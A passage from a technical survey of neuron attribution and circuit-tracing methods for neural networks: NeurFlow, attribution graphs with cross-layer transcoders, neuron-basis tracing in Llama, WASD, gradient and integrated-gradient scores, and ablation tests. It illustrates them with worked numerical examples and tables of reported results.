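LRP keeps the size of each contribution, so small effects count for less than large ones. In the earlier example with the target 5a − 2b, where NNSlicer's scores for g cancelled, LRP gives g a relevance of 10 through a and −4 through b. The total is 6, the target's full value.

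Keeping amounts can produce very large scores when contributions nearly cancel. If the three products are 3, −2.95 and 0.05, the activation y is only 0.1, and a relevance of 1 is divided into scores of 30, −29.5 and 0.5. Common variants of the rule add a small constant to y to prevent this. Adding 0.1 halves the three scores, but half of the relevance is then lost.

The basic rule also shares a weakness with effective paths. It divides actual activations, so in the four-input example h₁ gets most of the relevance and h₃ gets none. To explain a departure from normal, one would have to divide relative activations in the same way.

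### NeurFlow and the inputs of an intermediate neuron

Most of these methods were built to explain a classifier's output. In *NeurFlow*, Cao, Hoang and colleagues (2025) instead look for the neurons that determine what a chosen neuron in the middle of the network responds to. Like Zhang and colleagues, they count a convolutional filter as one neuron.

They describe what a neuron responds to by the 50 image patches that activate it most. The patches come from images that the network assigns to one class, which they cut up at several sizes because some neurons respond to small details and others to large shapes. They then define the neuron's "core concept neurons" as the set of at most τ neurons in the preceding layer whose removal would replace as many of these 50 patches as possible. With τ = 16 and a layer of 512 neurons, there are roughly 10³⁰ sets of 16, so nobody can try them all. NeurFlow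 uses a score to pick a set:

1. Find the target's top 50 patches.
2. For each neuron in the preceding layer, compute its integrated gradients (IG) score for the target. This averages the target's gradient over 50 steps as the preceding activations rise from zero to their actual values, then multiplies by the neuron's activation.
3. Add up the scores over all positions and all 50 patches.
4. Keep the 16 neurons with the largest totals, ignoring signs.
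5. Treat each of these as a target and repeat one layer back.

The cut-off always keeps 16 input neurons per target, whether the target has three important inputs or a hundred. Each target needs 50 gradients for each of 50 patches, or 2,500 in all, though a GPU can compute many of them in parallel. IG starts from zero here rather than from an average, so a neuron that is equally large on every patch can still get a high score, as it can with effective paths.

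### How NeurFlow forms groups

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Suppose one neuron's top patches show dog ears and wheels, and another's show wheels and coins. A single score between them would mix these roles.

NeurFlow therefore splits each target's 50 patches into clusters. It represents a patch by a list of numbers, the average activation of each neuron in the preceding layer, and repeatedly merges the patches or clusters with the most similar lists. A standard measure of how well separated the clusters are (the silhouette score) determines how many to keep. The connection between an earlier neuron s and a target a then gets a separate weight for each cluster j:

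w(a, s, j) = T(a, s, j) / Σ |T(a, s′, j)|

T is the IG total over the patches in cluster j, and the sum covers all of the target's core neurons. So an earlier neuron can have a large weight for the wheels and a small one for the ears.

NeurFlow groups neurons by comparing clusters across different neurons in the same layer. If the wheel patches of two neurons end up together, the neurons form a group for wheels, and either can also belong to another group. The weight between two groups is the sum of the relevant weights between their members. Cao and colleagues use GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, to name each group from its patches.

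In one application, they used the groups to examine why ResNet50 labels some images without bees as "bee". In a late layer, they found separate groups for bees, pink petals and green backgrounds. Most of the mislabeled images strongly activated the petal and background groups. Masking the neurons in those two groups changed the predictions to other classes, while masking random neurons made almost no difference.

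### How NeurFlow compares with ranking by weight

A much simpler way to find a neuron's main inputs is to look for the largest weights. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues did this in *Thread: Circuits* (2020), ranking earlier neurons by the size of the filter weights that connect them to the target. Cao and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 randomly chosen target neurons in ten convolutional layers of ResNet50 and GoogLeNet, another image classifier. They removed each method's top 16 neurons and measured the loss, which they define as the share of the target's top patches that survived. A lower loss means the method found more influential neurons.

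| Model | NeurFlow's loss minus the loss of weight ranking |
|---|---|
| ResNet50 | −0.082 |
| GoogLeNet | −0.013 |

NeurFlow did better on both models, but only by about four of the 50 patches per target on ResNet50 and less than one on GoogLeNet. Cao and colleagues give no measure of spread for these averages. On the GoogLeNet result alone, an engineer could justify choosing the weights, which need no data or gradients. However, weight ranking works only between consecutive layers, while NeurFlow can score neurons across a whole block of layers.

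Comparisons with random neurons gave clearer results. Cao and colleagues took 50 targets, set τ to 10, 30 and 50, and drew 100 random sets for each combination, for 15,000 comparisons per layer. In every layer of both models, removing the neurons that NeurFlow selected changed the target's top patches more on average than removing random ones. A few random sets had a larger effect, but the difference was negligible. Masking the selected neurons in one late layer of GoogLeNet also brought the classifier's accuracy close to zero, while masking the same number of random neurons barely changed it.

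The selected neurons are similar to those found by tracing from the output. When Cao and colleagues selected the same number of neurons with the contribution method of Khakzar and colleagues, the two sets shared 72 percent of their neurons on ResNet50 and 79 percent on GoogLeNet.

NeurFlow looks at what makes a neuron fire strongly. The top 50 patches include no cases where the target has unusually low activation, so the method isn't suited to finding out what switched a neuron off. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers define a neuron's role over a wider range of activations. They tested NeurFlow only on convolutional networks.

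### Attribution graphs

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In each layer, an attention block copies information between token positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a fully connected network, processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. At the end, the model computes a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

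Tracing backward through this architecture is difficult because attention weights depend on the input and many MLP neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid both problems by tracing through a substitute, which they call a replacement model. It replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs while keeping very few of its units, called features, active. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for their 18-layer research model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token.

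To study a particular prompt, they run the original model on it and freeze the attention weights at the values they take. They also freeze the divisors that the model uses to rescale its activations. The input to any feature t is then an ordinary weighted sum over earlier features, tokens and corrections:

hₜ = Σ aₛ × wₛₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is summed over every direct route from s to t, including routes through frozen attention. The product aₛ × wₛₜ is the direct effect of s on t and becomes an edge in the attribution graph. The graph ends at the logits of likely next tokens, but the equation holds for every feature, so a user can also see what drives a feature in the middle of the graph.

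The previous section described an attention weight that rises from 1 to 3 while the activation it multiplies rises from 2 to 5. Freezing the weight at 3 attributes the whole product of 15 to the activation. The credit no longer has to be divided, but none of it goes to whatever made the weight 3.

### From direct effects to a readable graph

A feature can also influence the output through a chain of others. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues replace every edge by its absolute value and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these rescaled edges, the total influence along paths of all lengths is

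B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. For example, suppose that u supplies 0.75 of a logit's input and v supplies 0.25, and that a feature s supplies 0.4 of the input to u and 0.8 of the input to v. The influence of s on the logit is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5.

Because the edges have lost their signs, opposite effects can't cancel. In the example with the target 5a − 2b, g gets the maximum influence of 1. But g would also get 1 if the target were 5a − 5b, where changing g has no effect.

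The cut-off applies to the whole graph, not to each neuron separately. By default, it keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the logits, and then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500. The table shows the effect on one prompt, where the model has to complete an acronym. The completeness score is the share of influence, weighted by importance, that comes from identified features and tokens rather than errors or pruned nodes.

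| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Most of the computation happens before the first trace, when the transcoder is trained. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that this would take about 210 hours on an H100 graphics card for Gemma 2 2B, an open model with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version, with a larger transcoder and more training data. Each graph then needs a backward pass for every active feature, or only for the most influential ones if the user wants to save time.

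### What the replacement leaves out

Frozen attention can hide the most important step. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on the correct option's label. It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that information had acted through the attention weights. They report that freezing attention makes their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases.

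The transcoder also makes errors. When it replaces all the MLPs, the 18-layer model's most likely next token stays the same only half the time, on prompts that exclude the easiest predictions. For a graph, Ameisen and colleagues add these errors back as error nodes, so that the outputs match the original model's exactly. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a trace stops when it reaches one. When a request for malware was written with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what led the model to refuse.

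The graph also leaves out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the prompt mentions a familiar name. If the model makes up an answer, the explanation may be that these features were inactive. NNSlicer's comparison with an average is meant for such cases. Ameisen and colleagues compared two prompts, one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looked at features that were active in either.

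The original model may also compute its answer differently from the replacement, even when their outputs agree. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues switched off features one at a time on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features in the original model. The rank correlation between these effects and the graph's influence scores was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is fairly good evidence that the graphs track real effects. However, the interventions covered only a few layers, and in a separate test the two models' responses to a disturbance diverged as it passed through more layers.

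### Tracing MLP neurons directly

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether language models need a replacement. They trace the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, without training anything new.

Each MLP computes the activations of its hidden neurons, then multiplies them by a weight matrix to produce its output. Earlier comparisons used the outputs as the units to trace. Arora and colleagues use the hidden activations instead, and this change alone makes the circuits about 100 times smaller.

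Their backward pass treats the model as linear around one input. It freezes attention weights and rescaling divisors, as attribution graphs do, and replaces each neuron's curved activation function with multiplication by a constant. Where the model multiplies two activations together, it uses the "half rule" from LRP. If the activations are 3 and 4, multiplying each by its gradient gives 12 for both, which adds up to twice the actual product. Halving the gradients gives each activation 6. The score of a neuron v is then

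score(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × gradient of the output measure with respect to v

where x is the input of interest and x′ is a comparison input. Without a comparison input, v(x′) becomes zero. One backward pass scores every neuron, whereas their IG baseline needed ten.

They tested the scores on subject–verb agreement. For example, the model should prefer "are" to "is" after "The parents", and the comparison input is "The parent". They computed scores from 300 such pairs for each of four sentence patterns, kept the top neurons, and set all other MLP neurons to their averages. On 40 new pairs per pattern, about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the model's preference for the correct verb. Setting those neurons to their averages instead removed almost all of it. The attention blocks kept working normally, so these neurons don't explain the whole task.

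The same approach gives scores for connections. To find the effect of neuron s on neuron t, Arora and colleagues multiply the activation of s by the gradient of t with respect to s. The target here can be any neuron. They then convert the result into the part of the output that flows along the connection:

flow = (effect of s on t / activation of t) × score of t

If t has an activation of 4 and a score of 2, and s accounts for 1 of the 4, the flow is 0.5. Blocking the gradient at the MLPs between s and t restricts the effect to direct routes, and this produced better circuits than counting every route. Still, preserving just over 80 percent of the model's preference for the correct verb took about 100,000 connections, which is far too many for a person to read.

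### How readable the neurons are

Arora and colleagues also traced how a version of Llama trained for conversation answers a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They kept the 257 neurons whose scores were at least 0.5 percent of the sum of the top five logits. As written, this cut-off drops all negative scores, so the first objection to effective paths applies here too. They then hand-picked 23 neurons whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital".

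Rescaling the activations in five of the six groups changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the descriptions. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of another state. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. These interventions are good evidence that the neurons influence the answer. The neatness of the six groups is weaker evidence, since the researchers chose the 23 neurons because they had clear descriptions and could compare the groups with those from earlier work on Claude.

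Researchers have not settled whether features are worth training. Ameisen and colleagues found that their features outperformed raw neurons on every measure they tried, but they had selected the neurons by activation strength. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody had run the tracing method itself on neurons. Their experiments show that neurons can match the features of sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a few active features. They did not directly compare neurons with cross-layer transcoders.

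*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence of sparse neuron computation in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the finding may not be specific to Llama. Its method searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours, instead of tracing each task separately.

### WASD and sufficient conditions

A neuron can have a high score in an attribution graph even if the output doesn't depend on it or it couldn't produce the output alone. *WASD* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for a small set of neurons that is sufficient for the model's next token. A set counts as sufficient if, with each of its neurons fixed at a certain value, the model still produces the same token for at least 90 percent of altered versions of the prompt.

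The search begins with *circuit-tracer*, an open library for building attribution graphs that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) described in *Circuit-Tracer*. WASD runs it on altered prompts and records each neuron's highest activation and average contribution to the output. Starting with the largest contributor, it then fixes each neuron at 6.5 times its highest activation and keeps the neuron only if this makes the output more stable. It stops once stability reaches 90 percent. Finally, it tries removing these fixed activations one by one and discards any that are unnecessary.

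Yu and colleagues compared this with fixing the top 3, 5 or 10 neurons from the attribution graph, using Gemma-2-2B. They tested on SST-2, a set of sentences with positive or negative sentiment, and CounterFact, a set of factual statements to complete. They tuned the multiplier for the graph's neurons as well. Instability is the share of selected neurons that change when a neutral phrase such as "In fact" is added before the prompt.

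| Dataset | Method | Same output | Instability | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Graph, top 3 | 46.4% | 0.166 | 3 |
| SST-2 | Graph, top 5 | 40.9% | 0.190 | 5 |
| SST-2 | Graph, top 10 | 31.0% | 0.052 | 10 |
| SST-2 | WASD | 91.9% | 0.048 | 1.5 |
| CounterFact | Graph, top 3 | 48.0% | 0.212 | 3 |
| CounterFact | Graph, top 5 | 48.7% | 0.250 | 5 |
| CounterFact | Graph, top 10 | 50.3% | 0.260 | 10 |
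| CounterFact | WASD | 92.6% | 0.103 | 2.8 |

WASD preserves the output at least roughly twice as often as an attribution graph, with fewer neurons. This is partly because WASD is designed to search until the output is stable, while an attribution graph ranks neurons by a different criterion. On SST-2, the difference in instability between WASD and the graph's top 10 neurons is within the margins of error.

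A bigger concern is that the amplified neurons might force a token that the model normally produces by other means, because a neuron at 6.5 times its highest recorded activation is in a state that the model never reached on those prompts. Yu and colleagues recognise that too large a multiplier would reduce the method to finding the output that a single neuron promotes most, and an average of 1.5 neurons on SST-2 suggests that this may already be happening there. The neurons are also units of the replacement model, so the method has the same gaps as attribution graphs.

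The method looks more convincing as a way to control a model. Yu and colleagues ran it on a few Chinese prompts to find neurons that keep the output in Chinese, then fixed those neurons while the model completed English sentences. The model answered in Chinese 89.4 percent of the time, compared with 60.4 percent with prompting and 14.8 percent when they fixed neurons from the attribution graph.

The search takes about 44 seconds on eight graphics cards, on top of the 38 seconds for the attribution graph. It is greedy, meaning it never reconsiders a neuron it passed over, so a smaller sufficient set may exist.

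## What gradient and activation scores measure

An engineer can also rank neurons without a trace or a search, by computing a score from their activations, their weights or the gradient of some output. These scores take little compute, and each measures something different. The target from the four-neuron example, o = 2h₁ + h₂ − h₃ + 0.05h₄, is simple enough to calculate them all by hand.

### Activation and weight scores

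Mean activation is the average size of a neuron's activation over a set of inputs. It does not depend on what happens to the neuron's output afterwards. On the image of interest, h₄ has the largest activation, 7, so it ranks first, although it contributes only 0.35 to the target's value of 14.55. It would still rank first if its connection to the target had a weight of zero.

Weight magnitude is the absolute value of a connection's weight. It uses no data, so it can't distinguish an input that is always zero from one that is often large. Here it ranks h₁ first.

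Wanda, a method for pruning language models, combines the two. It gives a connection with weight w and input x the score

|w| × √(average of x² over the sample inputs)

If the image of interest is the only sample, the second factor is just the size of the activation, and h₁ ranks first with 10.2. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) score a whole neuron by summing the scores of its incoming connections, which would give the target 10.2 + 4 + 0 + 0.35 = 14.55. Wanda measures only the signal that reaches the next neuron, so a connection that carries a large signal into a neuron with no effect on the target still gets a high score.

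### Gradient scores

The plain gradient of a weighted sum with respect to one of its inputs is that input's weight, so h₁ ranks first again. But h₁ barely changed on this image. The gradient measures how sensitive the target is to h₁, not how much h₁ affected it.

Multiplying the gradient by the neuron's activation estimates how much the target would decrease if the neuron were set to zero. The score for h₃ is zero because its activation is already zero, even though its inactivity raised the target by 2.

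Gradient times activation is a special case of the first-order Taylor score, which estimates the effect of moving a neuron from its current value h to any other value h′:

score = (gradient of the target with respect to h) × (h − h′)

The name comes from the Taylor series, whose first-order term approximates a curve with a straight line. Setting h′ to zero gives gradient times activation. Setting h′ to the neuron's average activation gives gradient times relative activation, which picks out h₂ and h₃.

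Integrated gradients (IG), which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the gradient at one point with its average along a path. If F is the target, x the list of current values and x′ the baseline, the score of input i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, all the inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline to their current values. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the total change in the target. In practice, a program averages the gradient at a limited number of points along that line, such as the 16 that Eswar and colleagues use.

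| Score | Question it answers | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | h₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | How strongly does the neuron fire? | 5.1 | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Weight magnitude | How strong is the connection? | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Wanda | How large a signal does the connection carry? | 10.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Gradient | How fast would the target change with the neuron? | 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × activation, or IG from zero | How much would the target lose if the neuron went to zero? | 10.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.35 |
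| Gradient × relative activation, or IG from the averages | How much has the neuron's departure from its average moved the target? | 0.2 | 3 | 2 | 0.3 |

IG matches the simpler gradient scores here because the gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere on the path. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves more generally that gradient times input, removing one input at a time, and a common variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all give the same scores on any linear model. So if these methods all use zero as the baseline but give different scores for a network, its nonlinear parts cause the difference.

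### How a trace differs from a gradient

The last row of the table contains the same terms that NNSlicer computes in its backward phase. The term for input i is wᵢΔxᵢ, where wᵢ is the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to that input. For a single weighted sum, an engineer could therefore get NNSlicer's ranking (h₂, h₃, h₄, h₁) from any library that computes gradients.

The usual gradient scores use a different baseline, zero, which is easy to change. The other differences appear when the calculation continues to earlier layers.

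Neither the gradient method nor NNSlicer's rule passes anything back through an inactive ReLU. The gradient passes through an active ReLU unchanged, but NNSlicer's rule can reverse the sign, as in the earlier example where a ReLU's input was above its average and its output was below its average.

The cut-off can also remove a neuron that gradient scores would include. Suppose a target has an activation of 100, and nine of its inputs copy the same earlier neuron and each raise the target by 1. With θ = 0.1, NNSlicer can drop all nine, because together they account for only 9 percent of the activation. The neuron they copy then gets no score, whereas gradient times relative activation gives it 9, the amount by which it raised the target. The cut-off does keep the slice small, while someone using gradients has to choose a cut-off afterwards.

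NNSlicer also counts signs, whereas a gradient adds amounts. In the example with the target 5a − 2b, neuron g's NNSlicer scores through a and b cancelled. The gradient of the target with respect to g is 5 − 2 = 3. Multiplying this by g's rise of 1 gives a score of 3, which is the target's entire change.

In these examples, gradient times relative activation is at least as accurate as NNSlicer's score. The algebra alone gives no reason to expect sign counts to identify causes better, so experiments would have to show that they do.

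### What a gradient can target

Software can compute the gradient of any activation with respect to any earlier one, so gradient scores, like tracing, can target chosen neurons. Cao and colleagues used such gradients in NeurFlow to score the inputs of neurons in the middle of a network. Activation scores have no target, so a neuron that fires strongly gets the same score whether the user asks about "truck" or "bus".

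Many gradient scores used for pruning target the training loss rather than chosen neurons, which changes how they rank neurons. For a classifier, the loss is usually −log p, where p is the probability of the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to a label's output before the softmax is p − 1 for the correct label and the label's own probability for any other. If a classifier gives a photograph of a truck a probability of 0.99 for "truck" and 0.01 for "bus", the two gradients are −0.01 and 0.01. A neuron that raises both outputs equally then has a loss gradient of zero, even if it strongly affects the "truck" output. Every score on this image is also small because the classifier is already confident.

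A loss is a reasonable target for someone who wants to keep the network's general accuracy. To study a specific behaviour, Eswar and colleagues instead score language model neurons by their effect on a refusal margin, a difference between token scores at the end of the prompt. They contrast matched harmful and harmless prompts because, they argue, scores from a single prompt would mostly pick out neurons that process the prompt.

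### Saturation

A gradient is zero wherever a small change has no effect, even if a larger change has a big effect. This is called saturation. In the earlier two-layer example, r rose from 0 to 5, which switched off h₃ and raised the target by 2. With h₃ off, changing r slightly does not affect the target, so the gradient for r is zero. NNSlicer misses r for the same reason.

IG gives r the correct score of 2. As r rises from 0 to 5 with q fixed at 2, q − r stays positive for the first 40 percent of the path. The target's gradient with respect to r is 1 on that stretch and 0 on the rest, so it averages 0.4. Multiplying that average by the change of 5 in r gives 2.

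DeepLIFT gets the same answer in one backward pass. *Progressive Inference* (2024) describes it as a generalisation of LRP that computes relevance relative to a baseline input. At each ReLU, it replaces the gradient with the change in output divided by the change in input. For h₃, the output fell by 2 while the input fell by 5, so the ratio is 0.4 and r again scores 2. NNSlicer already records both changes, so using this ratio in its ReLU rule would let the trace continue to r. However, *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (2023) cites evidence that DeepLIFT behaves erratically, while IG still gives reasonable scores, in networks that multiply activations together, as transformers do in every attention layer.

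Attention weights also saturate, because they come from a softmax. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score rises by about log(1/α), which is 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. The gradient is also about 0.001 there, so a linear estimate based on it is that raising the score by 7 would add only 0.007 to the weight, when the weight actually rises to about 0.52.

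*AtP* (2024) found this problem in language models. Many of the important components that gradient estimates missed were queries and keys, the activations an attention layer uses to compute its scores, at places where the attention weights changed a lot.

### Large changes and cancelling effects

Most curves are close to a straight line only over a short distance. If an activation a changes by δ, the target F changes by

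F(a + δ) − F(a) = F′(a)δ + ½F″(a)δ² + …

where F′ is the gradient and F″ measures how fast the gradient itself changes. A first-order score keeps only the first term, so doubling the change roughly quadruples the error. With F(a) = a² and a = 3, the gradient is 6. Moving a to 4 raises F by 7 and the estimate is 6, an error of 1. Moving a to 5 raises F by 16 and the estimate is 12, an error of 4.

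Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that this error comes mainly from the layers after the neuron, not from the neuron's own activation function. Across three families of language models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. When they corrected the estimates with the neuron's own curvature, which is easy to compute, the error exceeded 750 percent.

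The correction computes the second-order term for the whole network with one more backward pass. It usually helps, but it can overshoot when the change is very large. On one task with Pythia-410M, a small open language model, the correction raised the error from 22 to 47 percent. Splitting the change into five steps brought the error down to 18 percent.

Cancelling effects can also hide an important neuron. Suppose a neuron raises the target by 10 directly and lowers it by 8 through later neurons, for a total effect of 2. If the gradient overestimates the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is zero and the neuron drops out of the ranking. *AtP* reduces this problem by setting the gradient to zero at a later layer that carries part of the indirect effect, so that the direct and indirect effects no longer cancel. Of the three most significant components this recovered, two had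 direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, and the third had no direct effect.

### The Neuron Empirical Gradient study

A first-order score is a prediction, and researchers can check it by changing a neuron's activation and rerunning the model. In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) did this for MLP neurons in three versions of BERT and three of Llama 2. They used factual prompts that the model answered correctly, shifted one neuron's activation by up to 10 in either direction in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct token.

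For the neurons with the largest gradients, the probability changed almost linearly with shifts of up to 2. Depending on the model, between 91 and 98 percent of these neurons had a correlation of at least 0.95 between the shift and the probability. The relationship was less linear for randomly chosen neurons. In Llama 2, this may be partly due to rounding, because many of the gradients are close to the smallest number that the model's 16-bit arithmetic can represent.

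Zhao and colleagues call the slope of the fitted line the neuron's empirical gradient. Measuring it takes about 100 runs for one neuron, one prompt and one token, so they looked for estimates that need less computation. They tested three on 100 random neurons for each of 1,000 prompts. The table gives the correlation of each estimate with the measured slope, but omits the sign for the plain gradient.

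| Model | Plain gradient (size only) | IG | NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.996 |
| BERT large | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.9998 |
| BERT wwm | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.999 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.04 | too much memory | 0.78 |

NeurGrad takes the plain gradient and reverses its sign if the neuron's activation is positive. It needs a single pass, like the plain gradient, while integrated gradients (IG) needs several.

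The plain gradient's apparent failure on Llama 2 seems more likely to come from a difference in sign conventions between the measurements and the gradients than from a real failure in half the neurons. If the response is nearly a straight line, the gradient has to be close to the line's slope, including its sign, and there is no mathematical reason for that sign to depend on whether the activation is positive. NeurGrad's rule would be exactly right if a positive "shift" always meant moving the activation toward zero, but Zhao and colleagues don't describe their shifts that way. If the sign conventions do differ, NeurGrad's high correlations mean that the plain gradient works well once the signs match.

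The lower correlations for integrated gradients (IG) are also only weak evidence against the method. IG averages the slope along a path from a baseline, so its score need not match the slope around the current value.

### Errors and running times

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, provide a better test of the plain gradient. For each of the 14,336 MLP neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B, they replaced the neuron's activation with its value on a contrasting prompt and measured the change in the model's preference between two answers. They compared this measured change with the gradient times the change in activation. The model's three tasks were to complete a sentence with the right name, complete a fact, and make a verb agree with its subject. Each error figure is the total error as a share of the total measured effect.

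| Method | Names | Facts | Verbs | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change | 1.5% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 0.3 |
| The same, with 4-step IG for 256 neurons | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.9% | 73–74 |
| The same, with 256 exact measurements and a shared correction | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 1.3–2.7 |
| Measuring every neuron | 0 | 0 | 0 | 53–125 |

The errors could not be this small if the gradient had the wrong sign for half the neurons. The plain gradient is also at least 180 times faster than measuring every neuron. On two of the three tasks, applying IG to only 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly. The shared correction in the third row is the median error of the estimates for a representative sample of 64 measured neurons, and it is added to the estimate for every neuron left unmeasured. The remaining 192 measurements go to the neurons with the largest estimates.

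Estimates for larger components are much less accurate. Zhang and Wang tested mainly attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. They averaged the error over the five components with the largest effects and expressed it as a percentage of the range of all measured effects, so their figures aren't comparable with the percentages above.

| Model and task | Gradient × change | 10-step IG |
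|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8% | 3.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 63.9% |

IG nearly removes the error on the names task but not on the facts task. It moves one head at a time here, so with enough steps it should give that head's exact effect. The five-step version of Zhang and Wang's correction leaves almost the same errors on facts, 40.7 and 64.4 percent, which suggests that too few steps don't fully explain them. Zhang and Wang estimate that IG would take about 25 days per task on one graphics card for models of 8 billion parameters or more.

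Scores for connections may be even less reliable. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared gradient estimates with measured effects for the connections in a model. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the measured effects (R² = 0.27) and were about twice as large.

All these tests change one part of a model at a time, whereas removing everything outside a slice changes thousands of neurons at once. Zhao and colleagues also changed many neurons together and compared the result with the sum of the individual NeurGrad estimates. The prediction got worse as they changed more neurons and made larger changes. The correlation between the sum and the actual result stayed above 0.8 in BERT base. In Llama 2 7B it fell further but was still above 0.5 for 4,096 neurons with changes of up to 2.

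## Testing the scores by removing neurons

A score predicts that some neurons matter more than others, and researchers can check the prediction by removing neurons and measuring what changes. A slice can leave out thousands of neurons, so the test has to remove thousands together. It usually goes as follows:

1. Rank the neurons by the score, using one set of inputs.
2. Remove the lowest-ranked share, such as 30 percent, and measure the damage on different inputs. It should be small.
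3. Restore the network and remove the highest-ranked share instead. The damage should be large.
4. Repeat both removals with random neurons, taking the same number from each layer as the score did.

A score can pass one of the two removal tests and fail the other. If it puts the ten most critical neurons at the top and ranks the rest at random, removing the top neurons wrecks the network, but removing the bottom ones does about as much harm as removing random neurons. The bottom of the ranking needs to be right for someone who wants to delete neurons, and the top for someone who can protect only a few.

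The random comparison must remove the same number of neurons from each layer as the score does, because some layers tolerate removal better than others. Suppose a network has two layers of 1,000 neurons and can lose half of the second layer without harm, but hardly any of the first. A score that ranks every second-layer neuron below every first-layer neuron, but orders the neurons within each layer at random, will easily beat random removal from the whole network. Comparing it with the removal of 500 random second-layer neurons would show that it can't distinguish between neurons in the same layer.

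### Unfamiliar states

Removing neurons can also do damage that has little to do with their importance. When many are removed, the later layers receive combinations of activations that never occurred during training. The network may fail for that reason, even if the removed neurons carried little information.

The measured effect of removing a neuron depends on the value that replaces its activation. In the earlier four-input example, setting h₁ to zero lowers the target from 14.55 to 4.35, while setting it to its average lowers the target only to 14.35. Gradient times activation predicts the effect of setting h₁ to zero, and NNSlicer's relative activations predict the effect of setting it to its average, so a fair test should use the replacement value implied by the score.

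One response to the objection is to retrain the network after each removal, as Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 (ROAR). Retraining lets the later layers adjust to the missing parts, but it also lets other neurons take over what those parts did. The test then measures whether a neuron is replaceable rather than whether the original network relied on it. Retraining also takes a lot of compute, since each score needs a separate training run at each removal rate.

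Eswar and colleagues argue that controls can deal with the problem without retraining. If removing random neurons from the same layers causes the same kind of shock, any extra damage must come from which neurons the score chose. This is a good argument that the extra damage isn't just a general shock from removing so many neurons. But if the chosen neurons usually have larger activations than the random ones, setting them to zero disturbs the network more. A stricter control would also match the size of the activations.

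### Seven ways to rank the rows of a language model

Eswar and colleagues applied the test to five language models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They removed whole rows of the weight matrices in both the attention blocks and the MLPs. A row holds the incoming weights of one neuron, so setting the row and its bias to zero fixes the neuron's weighted sum at zero. They ranked the rows from all layers together, which meant ranking 1,376,256 rows for Llama 3.1 8B.

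They computed the scores on 128 short passages from Wikipedia and used 256 others to measure the damage. They measured it by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. The intact Llama 3.1 8B has a perplexity of 10.6. Its vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so random guessing would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

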